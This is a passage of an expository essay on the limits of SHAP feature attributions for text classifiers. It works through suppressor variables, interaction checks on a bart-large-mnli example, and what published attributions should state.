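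The theorem concerns complete and linear attribution methods, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that plain gradients detect sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. Sarpong and Commey's description of the theorem as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements is therefore too broad.

They recommend running the model on changed inputs to answer such questions directly. This can require many runs for continuous inputs. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a 1% change in output more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. Measuring the effect of deleting a particular token takes only one extra run.

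### Credit without association with the target

An input can have an independent effect on a model's output even if it has no association with what the model predicts. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines a suppressor variable as an input that is statistically independent of the target but improves the prediction in combination with other inputs.

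For example, suppose a model predicts a signal that is either +1 or −1. One instrument measures the signal plus noise, and another measures only that same noise. A model that subtracts the second reading from the first recovers the signal perfectly. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 0.5, the readings are 1.5 and 0.5, and their marginal SHAP values are 1.5 and −0.5. The −0.5 correctly describes how the second reading affects the output, but that reading alone carries no information about the signal.

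Conditional SHAP values don't solve the problem. If the noise follows a standard normal distribution and the signal is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the conditional values for the two readings are about 0.95 and 0.05. The second reading still has a nonzero value because it becomes informative once the first is known.

A critic's name could play the same role in a classifier of film reviews. Suppose a critic writes "brilliant" in every review, positive or negative, and likes as many films as other critics do. The classifier could give "brilliant" a positive weight and cancel it with a negative weight for the critic's name. The name would then get a negative score, although this critic's reviews are no more negative than other critics' reviews.

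Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for several popular explanation methods on a problem with two inputs and two classes. When the noise in the inputs was correlated, most methods assigned importance to an input unrelated to the class. The 2021 simulations, which included SHAP, had the same result.

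Giving the suppressor credit is a mistake only if the reader takes that credit as evidence that the suppressor is associated with the target. A value of zero would misdescribe a model that uses it. It is unclear how often this distinction matters in practice. The 2021 paper describes the effect as hard to estimate and recommends simulations that use realistic data from the field in question and have a known right answer.

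Adjusting the scores for correlation creates a different problem, because it can count the same effect twice. Basu and Maji (2020), in *Multicollinearity Correction and Combined Feature Effect in Shapley Values*, added a near-copy of one feature to a data set of house prices and refitted their models. In a decision tree, the original feature's SHAP value went from −261 to −129, and the copy's was −128. After their correction, both values were about −263.

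Basu and Maji regard the halving as an error. But the refitted tree is a new model that can use both columns, so its scores may well differ. The corrected scores also count almost the same contribution twice and, as Basu and Maji acknowledge, are no longer additive. They come closer to measuring how important the feature would be without its copy.

### SHAP as a division of the output

These objections apply only to reading SHAP values as effects. SHAP values can still be used for what Shapley designed his rule to do, which is to divide a jointly produced total. Any such division has to allocate the interaction among the tokens, so 0.25 is still a defensible share for "New" in the output for "New York".

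A SHAP value is a weighted average, with positive weights, of a token's contributions in different contexts, so it lies between the smallest and largest of them. A positive value therefore means that the token raises the output in at least one context, but not necessarily in the full text. For example, "good" has a value of 0.1 in "not good" even though it doesn't raise the output there.

Chen and Guo (2026) develop statements of this kind for financial language in *Shapley in Context*. They replace each absent phrase with a baseline chosen for its position, such as "financial statement" for "earnings", and prove several monotonicity properties:

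- If a phrase never lowers the output in any context, its score is not negative.
- If one phrase gives at least as high an output as another in every context, putting it in the other's place doesn't lower the score for that place.
- If including one feature without a second gives at least as high an output as including the second without the first, whatever the rest of the text, the first feature's score is at least as high.
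- If a feature contributes at least as much to one model as to another in every context, its score in the first model is at least as high.

They also show that the scores of different features in different models are not comparable in this way, so comparing them doesn't reveal whether gross margin matters more for Amazon than earnings do for Tesla.

The properties allow a good deal of dependence between words. Chen and Guo tested them on FinBERT, a language model for financial text, with a sentiment score from −1 to 1. In a statement about a company's strong earnings, "strong" scored 0.95 and "earnings" 0.05. When they replaced "strong" with "stable", "stable" scored 0.57 and "earnings" rose to 0.34. They expected "stable" to score lower because it is less positive, but they attribute the almost sevenfold increase for "earnings" to an interaction.

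Each proof starts from the model's behaviour and draws a conclusion about the score, but Chen and Guo sometimes infer the behaviour from the score. In a statement about Tesla, "gross margin" scored 0.12 and "earnings" 0.04. They cite the third property to conclude that gross margin is more important for Tesla, and attribute this to the company's rapid growth. But a higher score doesn't establish the property's premise. To do that, they would have to compare the outputs for the two phrases in every context, and each additional phrase doubles the number of contexts.

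Their larger test uses the risk sections of companies' annual reports. ChatGPT-5.2 scored each report's risk from 0 to 10, and each heading was one player. Silicon Valley Bank's report for 2022 scored 10.0, of which credit risks received 4.04 and market and liquidity risks 2.75. The other four headings each received between 0.22 and 1.02. Chen and Guo consider this consistent with the bank's collapse in March 2023.

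The result is weak evidence that the scores reflected the causes of the collapse. Wells Fargo's report for 2024 also scored 10.0, and ChatGPT may have learned about Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in training. Redundancy can also be hard to detect when a score is at the top of the scale. If several headings are each enough to bring the score close to 10, deleting the credit risks might change it very little, despite their SHAP value of 4.04.

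### Checking a suspect pair

A small example from Chen and Guo includes all the outputs needed to check a pair of words. The model is bart-large-mnli, which was also the fact checker in the user study. Here it assigns "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace", a description of the company Upstart, to one of six business sectors. Chen and Guo deleted "AI", "lending" or both and recorded the probabilities:

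| Words present | Technology | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| "AI" | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| "lending" | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The quantities of interest follow by subtraction and averaging:

| Quantity | Technology | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" added alone | 0.58 | −0.13 |
| Leave-one-out effect of "AI" | 0.51 | −0.49 |
| SHAP value of "AI" | 0.545 | −0.31 |
| "lending" added alone | −0.19 | 0.66 |
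| Leave-one-out effect of "lending" | −0.26 | 0.30 |
| SHAP value of "lending" | −0.225 | 0.48 |
| Interaction | −0.07 | −0.36 |
| "AI lending" as one unit | 0.32 | 0.17 |

For technology, half the interaction is 0.035, or 6% of the score of "AI", so that score is a good approximation of an independent effect. For finance, half the interaction is 0.18, more than half of the score of "AI", so the same word in the same sentence has a clearly dependent effect on that output.

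Each result for finance supports a different sentence:

| Check | Result | Sentence it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Remove "AI" | 0.33 to 0.82 | Deleting "AI" from the full description raises the finance probability by 0.49. |
| Remove "lending" | 0.33 to 0.03 | Deleting "lending" from the full description lowers it by 0.30. |
| Remove both | 0.33 to 0.16 | Together, the two words raise it by 0.17. |
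| Compute the interaction | −0.36 | "Lending" adds 0.36 less when "AI" is present. |
| Compare the signs | −0.13 and −0.49 | "AI" lowers it with or without "lending". |
| Compute the SHAP value | 0.48 | "Lending" adds 0.48 on average over the two orders. |

None of them supports the sentence "'Lending' raises the finance probability by 0.48 whatever else the description contains."

Changing the scale helps to explain the dependence. In log-odds, "AI" lowers the finance output by about 1.8 without "lending" and 2.2 with it, which is much closer to a constant effect. Most of the difference in probabilities arises because 0.16 leaves little room for a fall. For technology, the interaction even changes sign, from −0.07 in probabilities to about +0.5 in log-odds. (The published probabilities are rounded, so the log-odds are approximate.)

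The choice of baseline might also matter. Chen and Guo deleted the words, which left grammatical sentences. Replacing them with mask tokens or neutral words could produce different outputs and a different interaction. The grouping can't affect the scores when there are only two players, but it could if "leading" were a third.

### What the checks cost and miss

Checking one pair takes four model runs, including the run on the full text. Checking every pair in a text of 20 tokens takes 211 runs, which is less than half of Partition SHAP's default limit. But these checks keep all other tokens visible, so they can miss dependence that appears only when more tokens are hidden.

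Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a review contains at least one of the words "awful", "dreadful" and "terrible", and 0 otherwise. In a review with all three, removing one or two of them changes nothing, so every pairwise check gives an interaction of 0. But none of the words has an independent effect, because each adds 1 to an empty text and nothing once another is present. Comparing each word's SHAP value of 1/3 with its leave-one-out effect of 0 reveals this dependence.

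*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem. If either of two active inputs is enough on its own to produce the output, a test that removes them one after the other will make the first one removed seem useless.

In "River bank loan", the pairwise check detects an interaction, but comparing the SHAP value with the leave-one-out effect does not. With "River" visible, "bank" lowers the output by 0.1 without "loan" and raises it by 0.2 with "loan", so the interaction is 0.3. Running both checks therefore makes sense, although more complicated models can pass both and still have interactions.

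Only testing every subset can rule out that a token's contribution depends on which other tokens are present, and that takes about a million runs for 20 tokens. A faster option is to record each token's smallest and largest contributions across sampled subsets. Programs that reveal tokens in sampled orders already calculate these contributions, so recording them adds little computation. Sampling can still miss a rare combination of words.

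The remaining checks have different costs and blind spots:

- Each new baseline for a pair takes three runs, because the output for the full text stays the same. Agreement between baselines is reassuring, but all of them may produce unnatural text.
- Each new grouping requires another explanation of the whole text. If the model has only pairwise interactions, all groupings agree, so their agreement doesn't show that two tokens act independently.
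- Removing a phrase as one unit takes a single extra run. The result doesn't divide the effect between the words, and it can still depend on the rest of the text.

Averaging over replacement values adds sampling error. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on artificial functions whose only interaction involved a known number of inputs. Small samples produced false interactions between fewer inputs than the true one involved. With enough data they could estimate a three-way interaction precisely, but a seven-way one would have required an impractical number of samples. A fixed placeholder avoids this error if the model's output isn't random, because each subset of inputs then has only one output.

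### What a published attribution should state

Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. They organise the assumptions around five choices:

| Choice | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? |
| Reference | With what does the method compare the input? |
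| Path | How does it move from the reference to the input? |
| Perturbation distribution | Which changed inputs count as nearby? |
| Conservation rule | What quantity does it pass back through the network? |

SHAP values for text depend mainly on the first two. The path matters for methods such as integrated gradients, and the conservation rule matters for methods that trace an output back through a network's layers.

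Differences in these choices partly explain why methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A reader can't tell from one heat map how different another method's would look.

For the Upstart example, a caption could read: "These scores divide the change in bart-large-mnli's finance probability between 'AI' and 'lending', relative to the same sentence without either word. We ran all four versions of the sentence, and the interaction is −0.36." This caption gives the model, output, scale, players, reference and treatment of absent words. A caption for a longer text should also give the software, how the words were grouped, the limit on model runs and the likely sampling error.

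The caption should also report the interaction, although it isn't one of Sarpong and Commey's five choices. Two people could agree on all five and still not know whether the colours show independent effects.

### Claims about the model, the data and the world

Zhou and colleagues point out that an attribution score describes a mathematical property of a model, and that calling it "importance" requires a separate justification. Sarpong and Commey similarly warn against treating attributions as causal effects without assumptions about how the data arose. The Upstart example shows how quickly a sentence can move beyond the evidence:

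| Subject | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Deleting "AI" from this description raises the finance probability. | Two runs of the model |
| Data | Descriptions of finance companies mention AI less often than other descriptions do. | Counts from a labelled collection |
| World | Adopting AI makes a lender less of a finance company. | Evidence about companies |

An independent effect in the SHAP sense supports only the claim about the model. Suppressor variables show why it doesn't support the same claim about the data. Conditional SHAP values include information from correlations between inputs, but they still explain the model's output, not the true labels.

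Even claims about the model need testing. Zhou and colleagues trained image classifiers on bird photographs with random labels and added an artefact, such as a watermark or blurring, to the photographs in one class. A classifier could be accurate only by using the artefact. Accuracy exceeded 95% in 70% of runs, and in those runs nearly all the credit should have gone to the affected area. SHAP did best of the five methods, but on average only 69% of its credit fell in affected areas that covered 40% of the image.

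Chen and Guo's explanation of the Tesla scores uses the company's finances to justify how a sentiment classifier treats two phrases, so it mixes facts about the company with the model's behavior. They keep the facts and the model's behavior separate in their example of the Voleon Group, a hedge fund that uses AI for trading. Bart-large-mnli gave Voleon's description a 64% probability of belonging to technology and only 14% of belonging to finance, which they knew was wrong.

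For the finance output, "artificial intelligence and machine learning" scored −0.20, while "quantitative investment management" scored 0.11 and "trading strategies" 0.06. Chen and Guo conclude that the model is relatively insensitive to some financial terms and may need further training on financial text. This is a reasonable use of SHAP values, because they know from facts about the company that the model is wrong and use the scores only to help locate the fault. Deleting the AI phrase would be a useful next check. If the finance probability then rose sharply, the model might respond to the financial terms, but only when the AI phrase is absent.
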